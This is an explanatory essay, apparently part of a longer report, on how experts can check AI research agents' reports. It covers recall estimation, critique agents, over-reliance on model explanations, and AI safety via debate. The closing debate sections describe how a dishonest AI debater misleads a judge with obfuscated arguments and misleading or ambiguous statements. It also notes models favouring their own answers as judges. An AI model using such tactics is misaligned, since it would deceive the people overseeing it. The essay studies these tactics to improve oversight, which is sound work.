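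How much it matters to miss 100 relevant documents depends on how many the search kept. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. A legal team that kept 2,000 relevant files and missed 100 would have a recall of 95%. A research agent that used 40 relevant studies and missed 100 would have a recall of 29%. To be 95% confident that the agent had missed no more than two studies, a checker would have to read about 6,300 of the 10,000 documents.

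Lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents to estimate elusion, the share of documents set aside as irrelevant that are actually relevant. A sample of that size gives an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which is a margin of 20,000 documents either way if a million were set aside.

A sample with no errors can easily reassure people too much. In the policy review described in *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,413 of 43,142 articles. Two team members read 100 of the excluded articles and found no mistakes. The researchers estimated that fewer than 1% of the exclusions were wrong, but their confidence interval ran up to 4%. At 4%, GPT-4 would have wrongly excluded about 1,650 articles, almost as many as the 1,729 it kept.

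Screening every record a second time can find eligible studies that a sample would probably miss. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of AI in breast cancer screening, excluded 1,592 records on its first pass. A second screening procedure disagreed with 242 of those exclusions, and three of the disputed records were eligible studies. One covered 463,094 women in Germany. A random sample of 242 excluded records would have had only about a 40% chance of including any of the three. The drawback is that a person or another system has to go through every record again.

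### When to stop screening

Reviewers often use software that ranks records by likely relevance, so they find most of the relevant ones early and then have to decide when to stop. A simple approach is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* notes that this makes the cost predictable but can't adapt to the difficulty of the search or the recall the reviewers want. A research agent that stops when it reaches its limit on tool calls has the same weakness.

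*PARIS* (2026), a paper on a system that automates literature reviews, describes the stopping point as a question that is still central to screening. It cites statistical criteria by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which trade extra reading against the risk of missing records. A test of this kind starts by assuming that recall is still below the target and works out the smallest number of relevant records, K, that would then remain:

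K = (records found ÷ target recall, rounded down) − records found + 1

The reviewers then read a random sample of n records from the M they haven't screened. If none is relevant, they can stop once

C(M − K, n) ÷ C(M, n) ≤ 0.05

The left side is the probability that the sample misses all K records, calculated the same way as for a report with K wrong claims.

Suppose reviewers have 10,000 ranked records. They have screened 3,000, found 57 relevant ones and want a recall of 95%. If recall were below 95%, at least four relevant records would remain among the other 7,000. To stop, the reviewers would need to read a random sample of about 3,690 of those and find no relevant records. They would then have read 6,690 records in total and could leave about a third unread. For a target of 80%, the test would assume at least 15 remaining relevant records, and a sample of about 1,270 with none would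 be enough. If the reviewers do find a relevant record in the sample, they have to count it in the test and usually read more.

The reviewers also have to avoid repeating a test until it passes by chance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common procedure in which a team samples the unread documents, stops if none is relevant, and otherwise adds the sample to the software's training data and tries again later. The repeated attempts make the search look more complete than it is, and the same problem arises when someone reruns an agent until its report passes a check.

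### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They then make a second catch and count the marked fish. Capture-recapture estimation applies the same idea to two searches of the literature:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose agent A finds 40 relevant studies and agent B finds 30, with 24 in common. B found 24 of A's 40 studies, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the relevant studies, there are 50 in total. The two agents found 46 different studies between them, so they probably missed about four. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and they could plausibly have missed anywhere from none to about nine.

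The calculation works only if the searches are independent, meaning that whether A finds a study doesn't change B's chance of finding it. Searches by two agents that use the same search engine are not independent.

The agents can't find a study that the search engine doesn't cover. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies and the engine can return only 50 of them. The agents could still find 40 and 30 studies, with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50, which leaves out half of the literature.

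Both agents are also likely to read the results near the top of the list, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If 29 studies were in common instead of 24, the estimated total would be 41, the same number the agents had found between them. Because both agents had overlooked the same studies, the doctor would wrongly conclude that nothing was missing.

Repeating a search with one agent doesn't solve this. The New Republic reports that AI review tools can select different studies when given the same question twice, but each run still draws on the same sources. Margaret Foster, a librarian at Texas A&M University, told the magazine that these tools can give users a "false sense that everything has been searched" because the tools lack access to some databases.

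A better second search would take a different route, such as following citations or searching trial registries. The mammography researchers did both in addition to searching databases, which gave them 801 more records and two more studies. Searches that differ too much create the opposite problem. If one agent looks mainly in psychiatry journals and the other in cardiology journals, they will find few of the same studies and the estimate will be too high.

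### Comparing an AI system with human reviews

If a systematic review of the same question exists, a checker can compare its list of studies with the report's. If the review includes 20 studies and the report cites 14 of them, the checker has six papers to look up. Some may be irrelevant to the doctor's version of the question, but looking up six papers is far quicker than screening thousands of records.

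The best-known comparison of this kind involves otto-SR, a system that uses language models to do parts of a systematic review. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025, Cao and colleagues tested it on 12 Cochrane reviews with 146,276 citations. The system reproduced and updated the reviews' main analyses in two days, which they equate to about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this figure assumes one year per review.

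Before that, the researchers compared otto-SR with graduate-level human researchers on other reviews.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping relevant studies (sensitivity) | 32,357 citations from five reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting irrelevant ones (specificity) | Same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from seven reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

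For the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, but the reported spread suggests that about three reviews lost at least one study. After two people had reviewed every discrepancy and verified the system's output, two reviews that hadn't shown a statistically significant effect now did, and the effect in a third was no longer significant.

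These results suggest that a human review is a useful but imperfect answer key. If all 114 studies were eligible, an agent that cited all 64 original studies would have covered at most 56% of the evidence. Some of the additional studies may have been published after the original searches, in which case the review was out of date but the reviewers were not careless. Human searches are also hard to repeat. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* bases this conclusion on 453 database searches from 100 reviews.

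Reviewing only the discrepancies also misses any eligible study that both otto-SR and the original authors rejected. The two-day figure may not include the time spent on human review. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that the otto-SR preprint reports no cost data and used a language model as a judge in its evaluation. Without cost data, we can't tell from the preprint whether checking the output cost more than producing it.

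Justin Clark of Bond University raised a more basic objection, telling Nature that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", in an article excerpted by Price (2025) on the library news site infoDOCKET. The system screened studies and extracted data, but it didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The June 2025 abstract, which Price also reproduced, described a workflow "from initial search to analysis". In the revised abstract, the researchers claim only screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. They have therefore answered Clark's objection about risk of bias and narrowed their claim on the rest.

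The missing search step matters most for omissions. According to a web summary of otto-SR, the user starts by uploading a file of citations, so the test provides good evidence about whether the tool wrongly rejects studies but almost none about studies that a search misses. Searching has been the weaker skill in other tests. The University of Cambridge's library guide *Generative AI and systematic reviews* summarises a paper by Clark and others in which generative AI tools found 4% to 32% of the relevant studies, and 13% on average. Current agents run far more searches than a simple chatbot and may do much better.

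Newer projects cover more of the process. *Automating Systematic Literature Reviews in Epidemiology with Agentic AI* (2026) includes search and retrieval in its pipeline. Cochrane's CESAR study is designed to keep up with such changes. It tests several tools against a shared control group and can add or drop tools while it is running, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026).

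### What a checker needs from the agent

Each method depends on information that a finished report may not contain.

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion test | Every document the agent rejected | Documents the search never returned |
| Stopping rule | The unread documents and the number of relevant ones found | Documents the search never returned |
| Capture-recapture | Two independent lists of relevant studies | Studies that neither search could reach |
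| Comparison with a human review | A review of the same question and its list of studies | Studies the reviewers missed or that appeared later |

The source list and activity history that commercial agents provide may not include the documents the agent saw and rejected. An agent can dismiss a paper it never opened after reading two lines of a search result. Some specialised tools keep records of these rejections. Elicit, which sells software for literature reviews, says its product records exclusion reasons and supporting quotes for every screening decision, and claims 97% sensitivity for screening abstracts. But a record of rejections doesn't include studies the search never found, and the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on such tools, reports that Elicit's searches have been less sensitive than those of completed reviews.

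Without the agent's records, the doctor could run a separate database search. Suppose it returns 1,500 records that the report doesn't cite. At an invented 30 seconds each, reading a random 300 takes two and a half hours, and if none is relevant, up to 13 relevant studies may remain among the rest. Reading all 1,500 takes twelve and a half hours. The cost model includes five hours for checking omissions, enough to read 600 of these records, so a doctor who can't risk missing a single study would need more than twice that time.

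Benchmarks for research agents usually avoid this work by measuring a different kind of coverage. For *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 100 research questions, and GPT-5 turned each one into a checklist that other experts reviewed. The checklist for a question about the US market for business AI services has nine items, including whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025 and whether it focuses on the United States. Because the checklists don't rely on a fixed list of correct sources, which would soon go out of date, the benchmark can compare 17 systems on questions whose answers change over time.

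A high score therefore means that a report addressed the parts of the question, not that the agent found the evidence needed to answer them. A checklist for the doctor's question might require a report to discuss the risk of heart disease and compare users with non-users. The report on the four small studies would meet both requirements, even though it missed the large study that reverses its conclusion.

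## Whether critique agents make expert checking cheaper

A doctor checking the report on the four small studies could search for a fifth without knowing whether one exists. A critique agent, a model that looks for faults in another model's report and gives evidence for them, can do that search instead. It might object to the sentence "ADHD medicines don't raise the risk" and link to the study with 50,000 people in each group. The doctor then reads that one study and compares the critic's argument with the report's.

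The use of model-written critiques to help people check work predates research agents. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique agent does most of the searching for flaws, so the expert should need less time for each claim. But the expert sees only the claims the agent flags, and may never check a wrong claim that the agent misses.

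### Three rounds of audits

Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement in three rounds, after one round in which their specialists worked unassisted. If the agent's verdict matched the specialist's, the label stayed the same. If the verdicts differed, the agent submitted its evidence and the specialist decided which argument was stronger.

Each round used a stronger agent than the last. The researchers told the specialists that both they and the agents had made mistakes, but not how good each agent was.

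| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Time per claim, compared with a fresh check | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 621 | 65.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| 1: SmolAgents on GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 55% | 80.4% |
| 2: DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 30% | 85.3% |
| 3: DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 30% | 90.9% |

The time per claim follows from the two columns before it. For the first audit it is

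(21.1 ÷ 361) ÷ (65.5 ÷ 621) = 0.55

Assuming a fresh check takes 17 minutes, an audit took about nine minutes in the first round and five in later rounds. Disputed claims are probably harder than average, so the saving on a typical claim could be larger. But the specialists had already studied every claim they audited, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the later savings to this familiarity. Someone new to the report would probably need more than five minutes to judge an objection.

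The audits added 53% to the time the specialists had already spent, which for the doctor's 200 claims would mean about 30 hours on top of 56. Wrong verdicts on the 143 hidden claims fell from 56 to 13, with less added time than hiring a second specialist to repeat the work, which would have doubled the hours. At the published prices, running the first two agents over 200 claims would cost about another $356.

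An expert with less time could audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed their data as if the specialists had audited a random share of the disputes in each round. With three-quarters audited, accuracy after the third round was 89.5%, 1.4 points below the result when they audited every dispute. With half it was 85.3%, and with a quarter 76.2%. They also tried accepting a change only when an agent acting as a second auditor agreed with the specialist. This raised accuracy slightly after the second round and lowered it slightly after the third, so the second approval blocked good corrections as well as bad ones.

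### What happened when the expert and the agent disagreed

Huang and colleagues also tracked each hidden claim through the specialist's first verdict, the agent's verdict, and the specialist's final verdict. The totals match the first round of audits. The counts below come from applying the published percentages to the 143 claims.

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share | Claims |
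|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Specialists switched to the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right and they were wrong, and in four of the 23 where the agent was wrong and they were right. With the agent's help, they reached 115 correct verdicts, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the agent alone.

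Of the 28 verdicts still wrong after this round, 16 were ones that the specialist and the agent had both gotten wrong from the start. No specialist corrected any of these, because a shared mistake doesn't cause a dispute. About 15 such cases would have occurred by chance if the specialists' and the agent's errors had been unrelated, so there is little sign here that they tended to make the same mistakes. Still, an expert who audits only disputes can't find the errors that overlap by chance. A later critic with different evidence can reopen these verdicts, and so can a random check of claims on which everyone agrees.

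The gains may also differ in an ordinary report. Since 84% of the hidden claims contained planted errors, a specialist who accepted objections too readily would still have scored well on them. The same habit would cause more errors in a report where most claims are true.

### Second looks and the first round

Huang and colleagues interpret the 32 corrections as people learning from a correct agent. But the audit gave the specialists a second look at the claim, a hint that it might be wrong, and the agent's evidence all at once. The researchers describe no control group that re-checked claims without an agent, so some of the corrections might have come from the second look alone.

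The later rounds suggest that the evidence mattered. The third round corrected a net eight hidden claims and the second seven, whereas repeated looks at the same claims should bring diminishing gains. Huang and colleagues also replaced the specialists with agents, each choosing between its own verdict and another agent's. Accuracy rose, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one or the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limited these audits more than the auditor's skill did. A control group that re-examined the disputed claims after being told only that an agent disagreed would still be a better test of whether the evidence mattered.

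The study also didn't test whether experts could audit a critic without first checking the claims on their own. This gap matters more for cost than the first one, because the initial check took almost two-thirds of the hours. If an expert could skip that check, the critic would be disputing the report itself instead of the expert's verdict.

Using the invented figures from earlier, DeepFact-Eval would flag about 36 claims in the doctor's report, including 15 of its 20 errors. At nine minutes per claim, a specialist could judge them all in about five and a half hours. If the specialist accepted 80% of the correct objections and 17% of the wrong ones, as in the first audit, the doctor would correct 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly change about four true sentences.

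A specialist working alone would catch 11 to 15 of the errors but need 56 hours. Using the critic would cut the bill from about $2,800 to about $500, including $232 for the critic. That total is still 100 times the price of the run. The rates in this calculation come from specialists who had already studied the claims, and they might not hold for someone who hadn't. Having reached their own verdicts may have protected these specialists from persuasive but wrong objections, but it may also be why they rejected a correct objection in eight cases.

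### Peer reviewers with an AI report

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of peer reviewers who started with the critic's report. The critic is a system that lists the claims in a research paper, compares them with other literature, reworks derivations and, where it can, runs the paper's code. It marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links each mark to the evidence for it. "Questioned" means that the paper's authors might be able to resolve the doubt.

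The human evaluation of FactReview used 36 papers and ten master's or PhD students with reviewing experience. Three students first assessed each paper without AI output. They found an average of 68.3% of the checkable claims, compared with 88.1% for FactReview, measured against a list that pooled both sets. When students examined FactReview's findings that were absent from the human reviews, they accepted 84.6% of them. FactReview covered 77.2% of the confirmed problems that human reviewers had raised.

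Each paper then received three new reviews, each by a different student. One student worked alone, one had a report from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and one had a report from FactReview. Review time was measured from opening the paper to submitting the review.

| Help | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per paper | Minutes per problem (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
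| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |

Most of the large time saving came from having any competent AI report. Codex alone saved 62 of the 71 minutes. FactReview's main advantage over Codex was in the number of problems found.

The timing excludes producing the AI reports, which could take up to an hour per paper. Reviewers could do other work during that hour, and the model charge averaged only $3.20, rising to $14.40 in total for papers on which FactReview completed an experiment.

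It is less clear what the reviewers did in 25 minutes. The papers came from a set averaging about 122 catalogued claims each, so a reviewer who looked at every claim would have had about 12 seconds per claim. Most of each paper must have gone unchecked or been checked only by the AI. The dataset's totals also imply at least 23 flawed or questioned claims per paper on average, so the assisted reviewers probably still reported fewer than half of the known problems. These results show that a critic helps people write a better review quickly, but not that 25 minutes is enough to establish that a paper is right.

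The scoring may also favour FactReview, because its own software generated the first list of claims, which annotators then corrected and extended. Problems the software tends to miss could still be missing from the answer key. Yue and colleagues also count only the known problems each reviewer found, and do not report how many unfounded objections the assisted reviews contained.

### Giving the critic a narrower task

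Developers have started to build critics into the agents that write reports. Apodex (2026) describes one design in its own technical report on Apodex 1.1, in which a lead agent divides work among several others. The previous version already kept its reviewers separate from the lead agent, because a critic that has read the author's whole chain of reasoning tends to adopt the same assumptions. The developer argues that separation isn't enough, because a critic that tries to solve the whole problem again can make new mistakes, leaving the lead agent with two unreliable answers to reconcile.

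In version 1.1, the critic receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet. It looks for counterexamples, consults a different kind of source, or checks details such as names, dates and formulas. Its reply names the disputed claim, the failed check and the repair needed, so the lead agent can reopen only that part of the work. The lead agent assigns extra investigations only to claims that are weak, disputed or essential to the conclusion.

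For the doctor, the critic might look for any study with more than three years of follow-up that reports a higher risk. This is closer to checking an answer to the video game question than to repeating the whole review. Checking that answer took fewer searches than finding it. A specialist could also judge the critic's reply more easily than a second ten-page report.

In the commercial version, another stage arranges the findings in a graph of claims and evidence, marks which claims are corroborated, disputed or unresolved, and gives the graph to a writer agent. The writer agent has to qualify or leave out any claim it can't trace to evidence. The marks should help a human checker find the disputed claims, if the product shows them to the checker.

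Apodex provides little evidence that narrow critics reduce errors. On FrontierFinance, a finance benchmark, the agent team scored 54.3 and a single agent scored 48.7, but the team also did more work in parallel, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from verification. The benchmark tests did not include the writing stage. Apodex acknowledges that its software doesn't guarantee correct sources or conclusions, and calls for human review when the stakes are high.

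A critic with a narrow task can also miss the context that makes a claim wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the doctor's report, a critic that checks "long-term use is safe" against its citation might never see the earlier page about short follow-up.

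### The cost of false alarms

Wrong objections take up an expert's time even when the expert rejects them. In the doctor's example, 21 of the 36 flagged claims are actually correct, so more than half of the five and a half hours goes to checking false alarms.

Specialists spend more time per real error as reports improve. Suppose a better agent makes only four errors in 200 claims, and the critic's accuracy stays the same. The critic would flag about 26 claims, only three of them real errors. The specialist would spend about four hours checking them, or 78 minutes per real error, compared with 22 minutes for the original report. A critic therefore has to improve along with the agent it checks. Otherwise specialists will learn that most of its objections are wrong and may stop reading them carefully.

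Developers can make a critic more cautious, but it then approves fewer sound claims. FactReview's normal setting marks a claim as supported only if at least two-thirds of the relevant checks find enough support. With this setting, it approves 77.6% of sound claims and wrongly approves 6.8% of problem claims. A lenient setting that requires only one successful check approves 84.7% of sound claims, but also 10.4% of problem claims.

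A separate label for missing evidence helps with this choice, because an expert can check claims marked "flawed" first and leave "unverified" ones for later. In FactReview, a language model assesses the evidence, and fixed rules then assign the labels. When Yue and colleagues let the model apply the same rules itself, wrongful approvals rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

### Errors the critic shares with the author

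A critic is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the report. Both may use similar models, run similar searches and rely on the same misleading paper, as happened when DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim about models for scoring long texts. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that language models favour their own answers when acting as judges.

Errors that an agent makes naturally could be harder for a similar agent to catch, because both may be prone to the same mistakes. The planted errors in DeepFact can't be used to measure this, because people made them and a critic had no particular reason to share them.

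FactReview was tested on 300 papers, 52 of which were AI-generated. It wrongly approved 8.4% of the problem claims in the AI-generated papers and 6.2% in the others, which could suggest that AI checkers and AI writers share a blind spot. But it also correctly flagged a larger share of the problems in the AI-generated papers, 79.9% compared with 75.2%. The two groups of papers differ in other ways too, so the results don't settle the question.

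Detection could fall considerably if critics do share such errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the doctor's 20 errors come from misreadings that the critic tends to repeat. If the critic catches 30% of those ten and 77% of the other ten, its overall detection rate falls to about 54%. Adding a second critic of the same kind would do little to catch errors that come from misreadings both critics share. A critic from another developer, or one that searches different databases, has a better chance of catching them.

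Human experts can also share the critic's errors if they rely on it. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most future audits of their benchmark. They worry that repeated updates could adapt the labels to the way the agents search, so they will bring experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

### When an explanation persuades too well

An expert can save time on an objection by reading the critic's explanation instead of its sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured this with 80 online workers and GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. The workers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive, though half were true. One group saw only the claims, one also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and another saw the claims with the model's verdict and explanation.

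| What the workers saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model's explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Model's explanation | 74% | 35% | 1.01 |

Explanations cut the time by 60%. Overall accuracy stayed the same because people did better with a correct explanation than with the passages, but much worse with a wrong one. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed when an explanation was wrong.

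A better model reduces the average harm because it gives fewer wrong explanations. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time. If a model were right 95% of the time and people read in the same way, they would be about 84% accurate with explanations and about 78% accurate with passages. But some of the remaining errors would come with convincing explanations, and a reader who trusts those explanations has little chance of catching the errors.

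The problem persists with newer models. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from science articles, with about 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Participants had the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation. The paragraphs and explanations both saved time. People were about as accurate with the paragraphs as with the full article, but those who read explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this was worse for complex answers, which would be a concern for synthesis claims.

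The explanations in that study came from a model told to justify the answer. A critique agent is told to argue against the answer, so people who rely on it too much would probably reject true claims more often.

Other recent results are more favourable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations raised their accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer. People with explanations were also the best at recovering from the model's mistakes, but did so only 47.5% of the time. The results may be more favourable because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the reasoning, which is not usually true of a claim about a medical study.

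*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, varied the explanations, the model's stated certainty and whether the model was right. According to a thesis that summarises the results, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with having none, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. But evidence helps only people who read it, and *Show me the evidence* cites earlier studies in which few people opened the sources behind an AI answer.

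The safest way for a critic to save the doctor time is therefore to find the relevant evidence. The critic can supply the exact passage or table, and the doctor can read it before the critic's argument. This takes longer than reading the argument alone, and the nine minutes per audit in the DeepFact study may already include time spent reading the evidence.

Si and colleagues also showed people two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia passages. Each explanation was a single fixed text, with no chance to rebut the other or identify the exact step where the opposing argument failed.

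## How debate lets a judge check one line of argument

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides, and each wins by exposing a flaw in the other's case. The judge therefore doesn't have to find the weak steps alone, as a reader comparing two opposing explanations would. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. They argue that the judge could reach a verdict on a very long argument by examining only a small part of it.

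### From a long argument to a single statement

In the basic game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute now depends on how long a passport takes, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches and weather. An agent that switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses.

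For longer arguments, the debaters split the claim into parts. For example, suppose Alice's claim rests on 10,000 simple statements, arranged in a tree with four levels and ten branches at each split.

1. Alice states the claim and splits it into ten sub-claims, all of which must hold for the claim to be true.
2. Bob picks the sub-claim he disputes, and the debaters set the other nine aside.
3. Alice splits the disputed sub-claim into ten more, and Bob picks again.
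4. After four splits, they reach a statement simple enough to check. The judge rules on it, and that ruling decides the debate.

The judge rules on one of 10,000 statements (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). An unassisted specialist would need more than 2,800 hours to check them all, at an estimated 17 minutes per claim.

The judge needs to check only one statement because Bob guides the judge to a false one if Alice's claim is false. In that case, at least one of her ten sub-claims must be false. Bob picks a false sub-claim, then a false part of it, and so on until the judge sees a false statement. If the claim is true and Alice splits it honestly, every path leads to a true statement and Bob can't win. If only one statement were false, a random check would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

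Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a very large number. If the limit is about a million (2^20), Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this within that half, and after 20 halvings one number is left. The judge does some simple arithmetic along the way and then checks whether that number is prime.

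A doctor could use the same method on the invented report. Alice would defend the claim that all 200 sentences match their sources, and Bob would name one that he says doesn't. The doctor would need about six minutes to read that sentence's source, instead of 20 hours to read all of them. If Bob is right, the doctor knows that the report contains an error, but not how many others there are. If Bob is wrong, the doctor's confidence in the other 199 sentences depends on how good Bob is at finding errors.

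Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate for training, so it could take even less human effort. Once an agent has learned to answer honestly, it can answer new questions without a debate. During training, a model that predicts the judge's decisions could also replace the human in most debates.

### What the complexity result means

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple computer program that must finish in a reasonable time, defined as one that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question.

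Working alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid takes much less work than filling it in.

Alice needs a statement that stands up to every possible reply from Bob, each of Bob's replies has to stand up to everything Alice could say next, and so on for each round. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the number of moves is limited. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count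 the score after two strong players have finished the game.

The result holds only for optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best possible move, however much computing that takes. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge can, in principle, supervise much stronger debaters, but it doesn't show that this works with people and current models.

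"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%, because the liar could switch digits during the game.

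### Three assumptions behind the argument

Bob must be able to find the false branch. Suppose only one branch is false at each level and Bob finds it 90% of the time. Over four levels, he reaches the false statement 66% of the time. If he instead guesses at random among ten branches at each level, he reaches it once in 10,000 debates. Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

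The judge must also be reliable on the final statement. If the judge rules correctly 90% of the time and Bob chooses as above, Alice's false claim loses only about 62% of the time. Irving and colleagues worry that people may accept a false statement because they already believe it. The final statement may also be hard to understand. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, it could be a single logical step full of terms the judge has never seen.

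Finally, both sides have to accept how Alice splits the claim. If her ten sub-claims are true but don't establish the main claim, Bob has no false sub-claim to pick. Irving and colleagues also point out that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

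Later experiments with human debaters exposed more of these problems. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions, judged by people who knew little physics. Dishonest debaters combined true statements into a misleading argument, or used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later. The researchers changed the rules so that a debater could dispute whether the sub-claims supported the answer. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later rounds and so can't redefine its terms to suit them. These changes dealt with several tricks, but not with a dishonest argument whose flaw neither debater could find.

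### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without revealing them, but finding them would take far too much computing.

Suppose Alice claims that the number has no factors. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which interval to pick. Alice divides the one he picks into ten smaller ones, and they repeat the process. After four rounds, the judge checks one tiny interval, almost certainly finds no factor there, and rules for Alice.

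A debater can do the same with ordinary claims. In an invented version for the doctor's report, Alice has to defend the false conclusion that the medicines are safe. She makes two sub-claims:

- Users and non-users in the studies were equally healthy at the start.
- If they were equally healthy, the medicines are safe.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false, so exactly one of Alice's sub-claims is false, whatever the patients' health was. Bob may know from other evidence that the medicines aren't safe without knowing how healthy these patients were. Alice can split both sub-claims in the same way, and after ten rounds there would be 1,024 statements, only one of them false.

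The judge can't dismiss every argument of this kind, because an honest one can look the same. A dishonest Bob can also say that a long, correct argument must have a mistake somewhere and that he can't find it. Checking individual statements doesn't easily separate the honest argument from the dishonest one, because almost all the statements in the dishonest one are true too. If one statement in 10,000 is false, a judge who samples at random would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it.

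Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every step, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also doubted that the prime number example itself would make a real debate fail, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than following a proof.

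They conclude that a judge can still trust an argument if random checks would be enough to find a flaw. Random checks can be enough if the argument is short, or if it fails only when many of its parts are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by requiring the debater to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads every step and points to a wrong one, and the person rules on that step. In the invented tree, an AI system would read all 10,000 statements and the person would still read one.

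Under this protocol, the honest debater can win using not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A company training a model to write contracts could show a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract instead of the whole document.

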